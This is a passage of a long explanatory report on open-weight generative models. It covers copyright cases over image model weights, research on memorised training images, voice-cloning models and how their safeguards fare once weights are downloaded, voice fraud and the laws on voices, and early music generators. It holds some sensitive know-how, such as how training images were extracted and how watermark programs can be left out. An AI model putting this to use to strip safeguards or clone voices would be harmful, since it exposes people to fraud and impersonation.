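An open release makes the second question, whether the weights are themselves a copy, far more important. Training happens once, in a country the developer can choose, but if the weights are a copy, every download makes another one in whatever country the downloader is in.

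### Is training an infringement?

Nobody disputes that training involves copying, but there is disagreement over whether the law excuses it. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Stability AI itself said that the process stored each picture on Amazon servers outside Britain and then made temporary copies in the memory of the training chips.

In the United States, the legality of training on copyrighted works depends mainly on fair use, a doctrine under which courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal court in California ruled that training on copyrighted works was fair use, but left Anthropic's use of pirated books to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. Anthropic later settled for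 $1.5 billion. Also in June 2025, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta, whose Llama language models have downloadable weights, but mainly because the authors suing it had offered little evidence of harm to their market. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research start-up. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges made a point of saying it was not a generative AI case.

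None of these rulings concerned pictures. Getty Images may have a better argument about market harm than the authors did, because it sells photographs and, since 2023, has run an image generator trained on its own licensed library.

European law has exceptions for copying done for automated analysis, and German courts are applying them to a photographer's suit against LAION. Courts in Hamburg sided with LAION. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The case is about building a dataset, so even a clear ruling would not settle the legal status of model weights.

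### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 and had dropped most of its case by the end of the trial in June 2025. It dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain, and its claim about copied pictures in the model's output because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. A third claim, about Getty's database rights, depended on the other two. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later dismissed all three. In a short December ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she insisted that the order say Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could say the court had decided them.

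Getty's remaining copyright claim was about imports. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" of a work, except for private and domestic use. An article made abroad counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training on its pictures in Britain would have infringed its copyright, so weights trained on them elsewhere were an infringing copy. It accepted that the weights did not contain any of the pictures.

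Stability AI replied that the law covered only physical objects. The judge disagreed, since people now store copies in the cloud and the law was meant to protect copyright owners as technology changed. But she held that something can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Training had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but they were not an infringing copy because they had never held Getty's pictures, even briefly.

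Getty won part of its trade-mark claim. The previews on its websites carry a "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark, and Stable Diffusion sometimes generated images containing a recognisable version of it. The judge found that version 1, as offered through Stability AI's hosted services, had infringed the iStock marks, and that version 2 had infringed the Getty marks. She based this on a handful of example pictures and called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". There was no evidence that anyone in Britain had generated such watermarks with later versions.

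She also held that Stability AI was not directly liable for downloads of the original 2022 release, because it had only linked to CompVis' download pages. Getty had not argued that Stability AI and CompVis were jointly liable. Anyone with a British claim over those downloads would therefore probably have to sue the researchers or their university, who have much less money than Stability AI's investors.

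In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point on which she thought reasonable lawyers could differ. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

A win for Getty could be costly for Stability AI, because the judge also made findings in case she was wrong about the law. She found that a download counts as an import, that people in Britain may have downloaded versions 2 and XL millions of times, and that Stability AI knew its training data included copyrighted pictures taken without consent. In an internal chat in June 2022, staff predicted "a ton of noise" over this even if the company turned out to have acted legally.

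### What the weights remember

Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures, so the court did not have to determine how much Stable Diffusion had memorised. The weights file is far too small to hold every training picture, but it could hold a few.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues looked for memorised pictures in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data and generated 500 new pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in total. Each attempt began with different random noise, so the 500 results should have varied. If at least ten were almost identical, the model had probably memorised something, so the researchers compared the results with the original.

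The researchers found 94 copies with a strict automatic measure and 109 by eye. The higher count is about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried, even though they had chosen the pictures most likely to be copied.

Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data. That finding somewhat overstates the role of duplication, because the researchers had searched only among duplicates. They also tried 10,000 of the most unusual pictures in the dataset on Stable Diffusion and extracted none, but they extracted three of the 500 they tried on Google's Imagen.

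Duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely. Each picture moves the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the error on that picture, while the other pictures in the batch pull them in other directions. A picture that appears once therefore has little lasting effect, but one that appears 100 times pulls the weights the same way 100 times in each pass through the data, until it can be easier for the network to learn that picture than a general rule. The experts in the Getty case agreed that duplication was the presumed main cause of memorisation. The watermarks are probably an extreme case of this, since Stability AI admitted that one part of the dataset contained about 12.3 million items from Getty.

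In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues counted partial copies as well as whole ones. They generated pictures from 9,000 training captions and compared them with 12 million training pictures. About 1.9% of the generated pictures were similar enough to suggest copying, often of an object or background rather than a whole picture. The researchers searched only about half a percent of the training data, so the true rate may be higher. The two studies measured different things, and neither shows what share of the training data the model memorised.

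A photograph that appeared on one website seems very unlikely to be extractable from Stable Diffusion. The risk is much higher for famous paintings, film posters and product photographs that hundreds of shops reuse.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich found that a model's weights did contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely intact in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they generate. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the outputs were too close to the lyrics used in training to be a coincidence, so the weights had to contain the lyrics in some form.

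EU law forbids unauthorised reproduction "in any form", in whole or in part. The court held that lyrics spread across a model's weights as numbers are still a reproduction if a computer can be used to make them readable again. It also held that the exception for automated analysis did not apply, because that exception covers copies made to analyse a work, and the court saw no analytical purpose in leaving the complete lyrics in OpenAI's finished model. The judgment was open to appeal.

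The two rulings differ mostly because the evidence differed. GEMA proved memorisation of particular songs, whereas Getty did not allege it. Both courts asked whether the model contained the claimant's work, and both answers are reasonable on the facts before them. A photographer who could extract their own picture from Stable Diffusion would have a much stronger case in London than Getty did. If the model had not memorised the picture, the photographer would probably lose this argument in Munich too.

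The courts might still disagree about a memorised picture. The London judge described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns, which suggests she might hesitate to call them a copy just because a prompt can reproduce a picture. Lyrics are also easier to memorise than pictures, since they are short and hundreds of websites print the same words.

### The American cases

A group of artists led by Sarah Andersen sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in California in January 2023, and later added Runway as a defendant. According to the law firm Troutman (2023), Judge William Orrick was at first unsure whether they were claiming that Stable Diffusion contained actual copies of their pictures or only that it could reconstruct them, and he was sceptical of the second theory.

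The artists rewrote their complaint, and in August 2024 Orrick let two important theories go ahead. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, these are that the model is itself an infringing copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. Orrick found both plausible, which at that stage means only that the artists may try to prove them. Both depend on whether the artists' works are inside the model in some form, so research on memorisation is likely to be central.

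Judge Orrick will return to the question at summary judgment, when he decides which claims need a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he has moved that hearing to 29 September 2027, the second delay in a year. The trial was due to begin in September 2026 but now has no date.

Getty is also suing Stability AI in California, where it can still pursue its claim about training. AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson let most of the case proceed on 24 April 2026. The trial is scheduled for January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

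A newer case could affect hosting sites. In July 2026 EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 pictures that it says were in LAION's datasets. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability AI argues that training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late, since the model and datasets had been public for more than three years. The court had scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027. If EVOX showed that the weights were a copy, it could argue that each new download is a new infringement with its own time limit. If the court agreed, a developer could be sued over the file for as long as it stayed online.

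### What a claimant could demand

None of these American judges has yet decided whether an image model's weights are a copy, so the consequences for a developer depend on which view prevails.

| Ruling | What a claimant could demand |
|---|---|
| London, as it stands | Trade-mark remedies for watermarks; nothing for weights that never contained the claimant's work |
| London, if Getty wins its appeal | Damages, and an order against supplying the weights to people in Britain |
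| Munich | An end to the copying, information about its extent, and damages, for each work the claimant can show the model memorised |
| California, if the artists prove their theories | Damages, an order against further distribution, and possibly the destruction of copies |

American law allows statutory damages of at least $750 for each registered work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because damages are counted per work, repeated downloads don't multiply the award, but a large training set can still make it very large. If EVOX won and a court counted all 104,000 photographs as separate registered works, the usual minimum would be $78 million, slightly more than Stability AI raised in August 2026.

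A win for Getty in London would favour hosted models over downloadable ones. The judge found that using DreamStudio does not import anything, because the weights stay on servers abroad. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that if Getty won, Stability AI could avoid liability by offering only the web version. The exception for private use might also protect home users, but a company that ran the downloaded weights in its business would face a greater risk of liability.

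Hosting a model carries a separate risk, because the developer takes part in producing every picture. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT wrote. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computer can more plausibly blame the user for the output.

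A developer that loses a case over a hosted model can comply with the judgment. Stability AI blocked the prompts Getty complained about and gave the court an undertaking. By December 2025 it had retired every version of the model at issue, and the judge saw no need to add a formal warning of punishment to her order. If the weights themselves count as a copy, filtering the output is not enough, but the developer can still remove duplicates from the training data, train a new model and delete the old one.

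After a model's weights are published, a court can order the developer to stop distributing them and can order a hosting site to take them down if the site is a defendant. It generally cannot bind people who already have the weights, because they are not parties to the case. The claimant would have to find and sue them one at a time, in whatever countries they live. Stability AI has retired version 2, but the copies people had already downloaded still work and can still produce images with a Getty watermark.

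## Has speech synthesis followed the same path?

Speech synthesis, the production of spoken audio from text, has mostly followed the same path as image generation. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew a downloadable speech model called VibeVoice eleven days after publishing it, but copies were still online a year later. One difference is that a developer can publish a speech model without the part that copies people's voices.

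### How a model copies a voice

Voice cloning means producing new speech in a particular person's voice. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) describes two main methods. The older one is to fine-tune a speech model on a few seconds to about five minutes of the person's recordings. In "zero-shot" cloning, the user supplies a short clip of the voice each time, and the model stays unchanged.

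Chatterbox, an open model from the voice company Resemble AI, works in the second way. *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A voice encoder turns the clip into a speaker embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents how the person sounds. Developers usually train such encoders to tell people apart, so two clips of the same person produce similar lists even if the words differ. The second part is a network of 520 million weights, built like a language model. It takes the text and the embedding and produces a series of speech tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound. A decoder then turns the tokens into audio.

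The network chooses each token s_t using the probability

p(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1), e, c)

where s_1 to s_(t−1) are the tokens so far, e is the speaker embedding and c is the text. At 25 tokens a second, an eight-second sentence takes 200 of these choices. If the user keeps c and changes e, the same sentence comes out in a different voice. Chatterbox also gives the network a few seconds of the original clip as tokens, six by default.

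Researchers measure the likeness with cosine similarity, which Stable Diffusion's safety filter also used. Ahmed and colleagues adapted Chatterbox to Bangla, and their version scored 0.58 with a five-second clip and 0.627 with a ten-second one. Real recordings scored 0.85, so software could still detect a difference. Human listeners noticed a much smaller difference, rating the clones' likeness 4.51 out of 5 and that of real recordings 4.79.

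Because the encoder is separate, a developer can run it on recordings of a few consenting speakers and publish only the resulting embeddings and the generator. People who download these can make those voices read any text, but they can't produce an embedding for a colleague or a politician.

Stable Diffusion was harder to split in this way. It needs its text encoder for every prompt, and it had learned the names of many celebrities. CompVis could have withheld the half of the autoencoder that compresses pictures, since generating from a prompt uses only the other half. But that would have hindered all fine-tuning, including by artists training the model on their own drawings, and people could still have typed a celebrity's name.

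The division is less neat in some speech models too. Microsoft's VALL-E has no separate speaker encoder. A general audio compressor turns the clip into tokens, and the network continues in the same voice. A developer can still withhold the half of the compressor that turns recordings into tokens, but this achieves little if the compressor is a standard one that anybody can download.

### Tortoise and the laboratories' refusals

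Open voice cloning is about three years older than Stable Diffusion. In 2019 Corentin Jemine published Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, free software that came with trained weights. In spring 2022 James Betker, an engineer working on his own, published Tortoise, a model he had trained at home on eight gaming graphics cards. It could imitate a voice from a few short clips, but it was very slow, which is why he named it Tortoise.

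The large laboratories then built better systems but did not release them publicly. Microsoft announced VALL-E in January 2023. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) notes that it needed only three seconds of audio to imitate a voice. Microsoft warned that people could use it for impersonation and did not publish the weights. Meta gave a similar reason for withholding Voicebox in June 2023. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which worked from a 15-second sample, and limited it to a small group of partners.

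The refusals did not delay open voice cloning for long. Coqui, a Berlin start-up, released XTTS in 2023. The second version came out that November, ten months after VALL-E, and could clone a voice from six seconds of audio. Coqui closed in early 2024, but its model remained in use, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did after its developers lost interest in it. In 2026, Arata and Kurihara still compared their own model with XTTS. On Korean, which their model had not been trained on, the two had nearly the same speaker similarity, at 0.747 and 0.741.

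### The open models of late 2026

By autumn 2026 there were dozens of open speech models. One enthusiast's comparison, *tts-bench*, covers 99 that run on home computers. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), launched in September, ranks open models on voice cloning as well as ordinary speech.

| Model | Availability | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Zyphra's ZONOS3-Mini | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence | Clones from 5 to 10 seconds of audio |
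| Resemble AI's Chatterbox | Open weights, MIT licence | Clones from about 6 seconds |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice-Realtime | Open weights, MIT licence | Preset voices only |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech | Hosted | Clones from 30 seconds, after a consent check |

Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* works in 43 languages and has 0.9 billion weights, about as many as Stable Diffusion. Its Apache licence and the MIT licence allow almost any use, including commercial use, and unlike Stable Diffusion's licence, they don't list forbidden purposes. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google's requirements. The longer clip Google requires doesn't mean that its model is worse at cloning, since 20 to 30 seconds gave the best results when Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested their Turkish speech system, *Alania-2*.

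Open speech models trail hosted ones in listeners' votes, but by less than open image models do. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* included 15 open models among 84 in June 2026. The best of them, Fish Audio S2 Pro, had 1117 points. The hosted leader that month, described in Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026), had 1219. A 102-point lead means listeners should prefer the hosted model about 64% of the time, compared with 72% for image models in September. Kokoro, an open model with only 82 million weights, was 153 points behind the leader and cost $0.65 per million characters of text. Hosted models near the top of the August table cost $10 to $85.

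These scores don't measure cloning, because Artificial Analysis compares models using each provider's own voices. They also come from listeners choosing the more natural of two clips. Someone who answers the phone hears only one voice, over a poor line, so a model that scores well below the top may be convincing enough for fraud.

Open models can beat hosted services in languages that are poorly served, such as Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers but few good speech models. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Chatterbox's middle network on 520 hours of Bangla and left the voice encoder and decoder unchanged. Twenty-four native speakers rated the retrained model's naturalness 4.56 out of 5, against 4.27 for Google's service and 4.13 for Microsoft's. The researchers chose the test sentences and recruited the listeners, but the result is still a good example of what outsiders can do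 with weights that a developer published mainly for English.

Some companies have begun to withhold the weights of their newest speech models. The French company Mistral had the third-best open model in June, but in October it launched Voxtral 3 only as a hosted service, unlike every earlier Voxtral (Bartlett, 2026, *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*). Saygili and colleagues, who work for a company that sells telephone assistants, published three datasets but not the weights of their model, Alania-2.

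### VibeVoice

Microsoft had refused to publish VALL-E, but it published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, almost exactly three years after Stable Diffusion's public release. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* describes a model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation, such as a podcast, with up to four speakers. Users could supply a recording for each speaker, and the model would imitate the voices. It came in two versions, 1.5B and the larger 7B.

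The Decoder reported at the time that Microsoft had warned of deepfakes and disinformation, that every audio file carried a spoken notice and a hidden watermark, and that the model was meant only for research.

On 5 September 2025 Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice, its speech synthesis project. According to the project's log (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025), the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave no examples, so outsiders can't tell whether the misuse was fraud, pornography or jokes about celebrities. Microsoft also took down the weights of the 7B model.

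By then other people had copies. *vibevoice-models*, a collection of the files on Hugging Face, traces its 7B weights to a copy that a user uploaded on 4 September. Accounts differ on whether the original was still available that day, but anyone who had downloaded it earlier could have uploaded it. The MIT licence lets people redistribute the files, so Microsoft had already given permission for these copies.

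In its original notice, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could be confident of that about a file on other people's computers. In the current notice, Microsoft drops this condition and says only that it removed the code.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. In July 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offered the 1.5B weights, and the site's counter, which normally covers the past month, showed about 35,000 downloads. The larger model was easy to find too. One upload, *VibeVoice*, duplicated the 4 September copy. Another, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, came from Eric Bezzam, one of the people behind Hugging Face's speech leaderboard. By August 2026, the development version of Hugging Face's software library could run the larger model, so users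 no longer needed the code that Microsoft had deleted.

Microsoft's next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released on 3 December 2025, instead has preset voices. Microsoft added more two weeks later, in nine languages besides English. According to a copy of the model card, *VibeVoice*, Microsoft removed the acoustic tokenizer, the part that turns a recording into numbers, "to avoid users creating embedding on their own".

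In July 2026, the collection page listed about 649,000 downloads for the Realtime model, 18 times as many as for 1.5B. Some of the difference must be because the Realtime model is smaller and faster, and people who wanted to clone voices may have preferred the 7B copies. Still, the gap is some evidence that many people who want a computer to talk don't need it to copy a specific person's voice. If so, withholding the encoder hurts users far less than Stability AI's strict filter did in 2022.

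Stable Diffusion leaked days before its planned release, but Microsoft wanted to withdraw VibeVoice. Although Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world and acted within two weeks, it only made the larger model slightly harder to find.

### Which safeguards survive a download

VibeVoice had more safeguards than Stable Diffusion did, but most of them had the same weakness.

| Safeguard | Example | After a download |
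|---|---|---|
| Withheld encoder | VibeVoice-Realtime | Holds until somebody builds or finds a replacement |
| Spoken notice or hidden watermark | VibeVoice | Holds only if the weights themselves produce it |
| Log of requests | VibeVoice | Lost, because the developer receives no requests |
| Statement requiring consent | VibeVoice | Depends on the user's honesty |
| Consent check | Gemini 3.8 | Possible only on a server |
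| Withheld weights | Voxtral 3, Alania-2 | Nothing to download |

The collection *vibevoice-models* describes the notice, the watermark and the log as "baked into the released weights". This can't be true of the log, because storing or sending records takes a separate program. A developer can train a watermark into a network's weights, but if a separate program adds the watermark afterwards, users can leave that program out, as they could with Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

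Even a hidden watermark that survives is of limited use against fraud. It could help an investigator who has the audio file and the right detector, but it doesn't warn a woman who hears a clone of her son's voice on the phone asking for money. The spoken notice would warn her, so a fraudster would remove it first.

The consent statement on the page for the 7B copy is stricter than Stable Diffusion's licence. It prohibits imitating a real person without "explicit, recorded consent", even for satire, and says the model is not "licensed" for such uses. But the model carries the MIT licence, which permits any use. A court asked to enforce the statement would have to decide whether it or the licence applies, and the user could cite the licence in defence.

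That leaves withholding the encoder as the best safeguard for a developer who wants to publish something. Kokoro's developer also withheld its encoder, and the model still became one of the most popular open speech models. The protection is not permanent, because someone with enough skill could fine-tune the generator on a particular person's voice or build the missing encoder, and once one person succeeded, others could copy the result. It also does little good while other open models that clone voices are easy to get. Like filtering an image model's training data, it mainly hinders casual users.

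### Fraud, fake calls and harassment

Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, compiled one of the broadest collections of evidence on harm from synthetic voices. They gathered 569 incidents from an AI incident database and two US fraud-reporting agencies, 1,067 reports directly from people in the United States, and 2,221 discussions on Reddit. They sorted these into 82 kinds of risk, from fraud to lost work for voice actors.

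In one case, a high-school athletic director made a fake recording of the school's principal making racist remarks. In another, criminals imitated a company executive's voice and obtained more than $35 million in bank transfers. Sharma and colleagues argue that celebrities can often get help from lawyers and platforms, while voice actors and people with modest online followings have little protection even though many recordings of their voices are public.

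The collection shows what kinds of harm occur, but not how common they are. The researchers sought out affected groups and asked about risks people anticipated as well as ones they had experienced. Sharma and colleagues also mention a set of 37.9 hours of recordings of celebrities and politicians, of which 17.2 hours were fake. That share doesn't indicate how much online audio is fake, because the people who compiled the set wanted to test detectors and needed plenty of both real and fake audio.

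Fraud statistics also don't separate out scams that used synthetic speech. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total includes losses to callers who used their own voices and to scammers who only sent text messages.

Little of this harm can be traced to open models. Sharma and colleagues name Tortoise and Coqui's software, which people run at home, as well as commercial services such as ElevenLabs, but do not estimate how much abuse comes from each kind. Cui and colleagues could look for traces of the model in the pictures they collected, but most fraudulent phone calls are not recorded.

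The best-documented political case involved a hosted service. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Investigators traced the voice to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. This was possible only because ElevenLabs had user accounts, so such cases are more likely to become known when the model is hosted. They are evidence that hosted services cause harm, but not that open models cause less.

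The marginal risk of open voice models is probably smaller than that of Stable Diffusion in 2022, when no hosted service would readily make sexual pictures of real people. Hosted services already made voice cloning easy. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six commercial cloning services and found that four required little more than ticking a box to claim the right to use a voice. Large frauds also came before most of today's open models. The best-known theft, of about $35 million, took place in early 2020, two years before Tortoise, although Jemine's software was already available.

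That could change if hosted services become stricter. A fraudster can now avoid Google's consent check by using a less careful competitor, but if every hosted service had such a check, open models would be the obvious alternative. People may already be using open models to make abusive sexual audio, since the larger services forbid it, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it exists or what people use to make it.

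### Laws on voices

The United States has no general federal law against copying someone's voice. Sharma and colleagues list the NO FAKES Act, which would ban unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness and require platforms to remove them, but it was still a bill in April 2026. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only pictures and videos, so it doesn't apply to a sexual audio recording in a cloned voice.

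Older laws cover some of the gap. Fraud is a crime whether or not the caller uses a synthetic voice. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. Neither measure affects the developer of the model.

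Illinois law treats a voiceprint as biometric data and restricts how private companies collect and keep it. California regulates contracts that let studios replace performers with digital replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is the strictest for developers. It protects everyone's voice and makes people liable for supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

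That test resembles the British offence for tools made to create abuse images. The test would probably cover a model fine-tuned to imitate one singer or politician. A general model like Chatterbox is a much harder case because it can copy anyone's voice, including the user's own or that of someone who has given permission.

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can detect. The requirement also covers open-source systems, and systems already on the market have a later deadline. A developer could comply by shipping a watermark with the model, but the mark may be lost if a user changes the software.

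### The release conditions for speech

Speech meets the six conditions that made the 2022 release possible, and it meets several of them more easily than images did. Training a speech model can be extremely cheap. Saygili and colleagues trained Alania-2 in about 210 hours of computing on a recent data-centre chip, while Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on an older and slower one. Nine-tenths of the training speech came from a larger open model, which produced 83 seconds of audio per second on a single chip. Making the 16,423 hours that they kept therefore took at least

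16,423 / 83 ≈ 198 hours

and at $4 an hour, the price assumed earlier for Stable Diffusion, the two steps together cost about $1,600. This leaves out failed experiments, discarded audio and the larger model's own training. The money is within reach of a hobbyist, so withholding weights can't do much to keep the technology scarce.

Public data is also plentiful. Arata and Kurihara trained their open model on about 170,000 hours of English, Chinese and Japanese speech, all from two existing collections. Some of the people recorded in such collections volunteered to read audiobooks long before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Others never volunteered, including the celebrities in VoxCeleb, a widely used research collection of more than a million clips taken from YouTube.

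Home computers can easily run the models. Willison lists two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-TTS, both with voice cloning, at 2.52 and 4.54 gigabytes, compared with 4.27 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion's file.

No law blocks a speech model before its release, and copyright is a weaker obstacle than it is for image models. Copyright protects a recording but not a speaker's voice, so an actor whose voice a model imitates has to rely on state likeness laws or consumer protection law.

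Some companies gain more than others from publishing a model. Zyphra and Resemble AI get attention they would otherwise have to pay for. Microsoft had little to gain from releasing VibeVoice and a reputation to protect, which may be why it reversed course while Stability AI never did. Mistral's change in October also fits this pattern, since the company now has a hosted voice product that free weights could undercut.

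The last condition, users' wish to adapt the model, works differently for speech. Some users do adapt speech models: Ahmed and colleagues taught Chatterbox a new language, and Hugging Face lists 85 models that cite the VibeVoice report. Saygili and colleagues found that a LoRA add-on, trained in about two minutes, made a clone noticeably closer to the original voice. But a user who only wants to imitate one person can usually do so without adapting the model, because a recording of that person serves the same purpose as an add-on for an image model. Civitai could delete its "Celebrity" add-ons, but for ordinary speech a hosting site has far fewer such files to find, and the general models that remain can copy anyone whose voice is online.

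## Has music generation followed the same path?

Music generators have reached much the same point as image generators, but about three years later, partly because developers feared copyright suits. The clearest example is Stability AI, which moved into music within weeks of releasing Stable Diffusion but followed very different rules there.

### One company, two rules for training data

In September 2022 a group called Harmonai released Dance Diffusion, a set of downloadable models that generate audio. They are diffusion models like Stable Diffusion, but they take no text prompt, and their clips last only a few seconds. Stability AI funded Harmonai and employed its founder, Zach Evans.

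Stable Diffusion was trained on 2.3 billion pictures without asking their owners. In TechCrunch's *AI music generators could be a boon for artists*, Evans said that the official Dance Diffusion models were trained only on public-domain recordings, recordings under Creative Commons licences (which let others reuse a work), and music that artists had contributed. Weights & Biases' *A Gentle Introduction to Dance Diffusion* lists six models, including one trained on the calls of Canada geese and two trained on the songs of Jonathan Mann, who has written a song every day for more than 5,000 days.

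Evans gave his reasons in an interview, Weights & Biases' *Harmonai, Dance Diffusion and The Audio Generation Revolution*. He had been testing his methods on electronic music, but he would not release a model trained on copyrighted recordings because he had no reliable way to check whether it had memorised them. He also recalled Napster, the file-sharing service that shut down after the record industry sued it, and expected the industry's American trade body, the RIAA, to treat a carelessly developed music generator the same way. Many of his friends were DJs and producers, and he didn't want to take away their income.

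The musician Claire L. Evans, whose band YACHT had trained an AI model on its own songs, doubted that ethics had much to do with it. She told TechCrunch that "copyright law in music is very strict and more aggressively enforced." Zach Evans's remarks partly support her, since he said he would love to eventually have a model trained on all known music.

The two releases are not perfectly comparable, because different people built the two models and each Dance Diffusion model learned from a small collection, which makes memorisation more likely. But other companies behaved in the same way. Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement* drew on interviews with seven music companies in the winter of 2022–23, none of which had released a model trained on large amounts of unlicensed music. The founders cited lawsuits and loyalty to fellow musicians, and some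 also wanted data that no competitor had. A company whose main advantage is a private music collection has little reason to publish a model trained on it.

The one important exception was Jukebox, which OpenAI published in 2020 under a licence that prohibited commercial use. The model was trained on 1.2 million songs and could imitate singers such as Katy Perry and Frank Sinatra. It took hours to produce a minute of muffled sound, so it did not threaten anyone's sales, but its release shows that copyright had not made an open release impossible.

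Harmonai's rule did not bind its users either. Evans also published a program for fine-tuning the models, and by early October members of Harmonai's online community had versions trained on music by Billy Joel, the Beatles and Daft Punk.

### Riffusion: music from pictures of sound

In December 2022 Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros generated music with Stable Diffusion itself. As they explain in *Riffusion*, they fine-tuned version 1.5 on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. They did not change the network's design.

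In a spectrogram, time runs from left to right and pitch from bottom to top, and the brightness of each point shows how loud that pitch is at that moment. A steady note appears as a horizontal line and a drumbeat as a vertical one. Each Riffusion picture covers about five seconds, so each of its 512 columns stands for roughly a hundredth of a second. Given a prompt like "funk bassline with a jazzy saxophone solo", the model draws a spectrogram, and a separate program turns it into sound.

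That last step is harder than it seems, because the picture leaves something out. Any short piece of sound is a sum of waves of the form

a × sin(2πft + φ)

where f is the pitch, a the loudness and φ the phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. Riffusion's spectrograms record a for every pitch and moment but not φ. Suppose two waves have the same pitch and a loudness of 1. If they start together, they add up to a wave of loudness 2. If one starts half a cycle later, they cancel out and leave silence. The slices of sound behind neighbouring columns overlap, so wrong phases make them partly cancel each other, and the music sounds hollow or smeared.

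Forsgren and Martiros left the phases out because they are chaotic and hard for a model to learn. Their program estimates them afterwards with the standard Griffin-Lim algorithm. The algorithm guesses the phases, builds a sound from them, and measures that sound's spectrogram. It then keeps the measured phases, restores the loudness values from the model's picture, and repeats. The result gets more consistent with each round but remains an approximation. Zach Evans, who made synthesiser music, thought it absurd to discard the phase, and Dance Diffusion works directly on the sound wave instead.

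Riffusion is the most direct case of the 2022 release spreading to another medium. Forsgren and Martiros could build it as a hobby project because they had Stable Diffusion's weights. The text encoder already connected words such as "jazz" with related ones, and the interfaces and editing tools that users had written for Stable Diffusion worked on spectrograms without changes. *Riffusion v1 Model* also passed on Stable Diffusion's licence, as its terms required. Riffusion has since become a commercial service. Later music models do not use Stable Diffusion's weights, but many borrow its method of running diffusion on a compressed version of the data.

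### Different data for hosted and downloadable models

In September 2023, Stability AI launched Stable Audio, a hosted music generator trained on about 800,000 files from AudioSparx, a stock music library, with the library's permission. According to sixpeas, in *Stability AI and ethics of genAI for music*, the company said on its website that it would also release an open model "trained on different data". It gave no reason for the difference, but a library would probably be warier of an open model, because it can stop cooperating with a hosted service but cannot take back weights that the public has downloaded.

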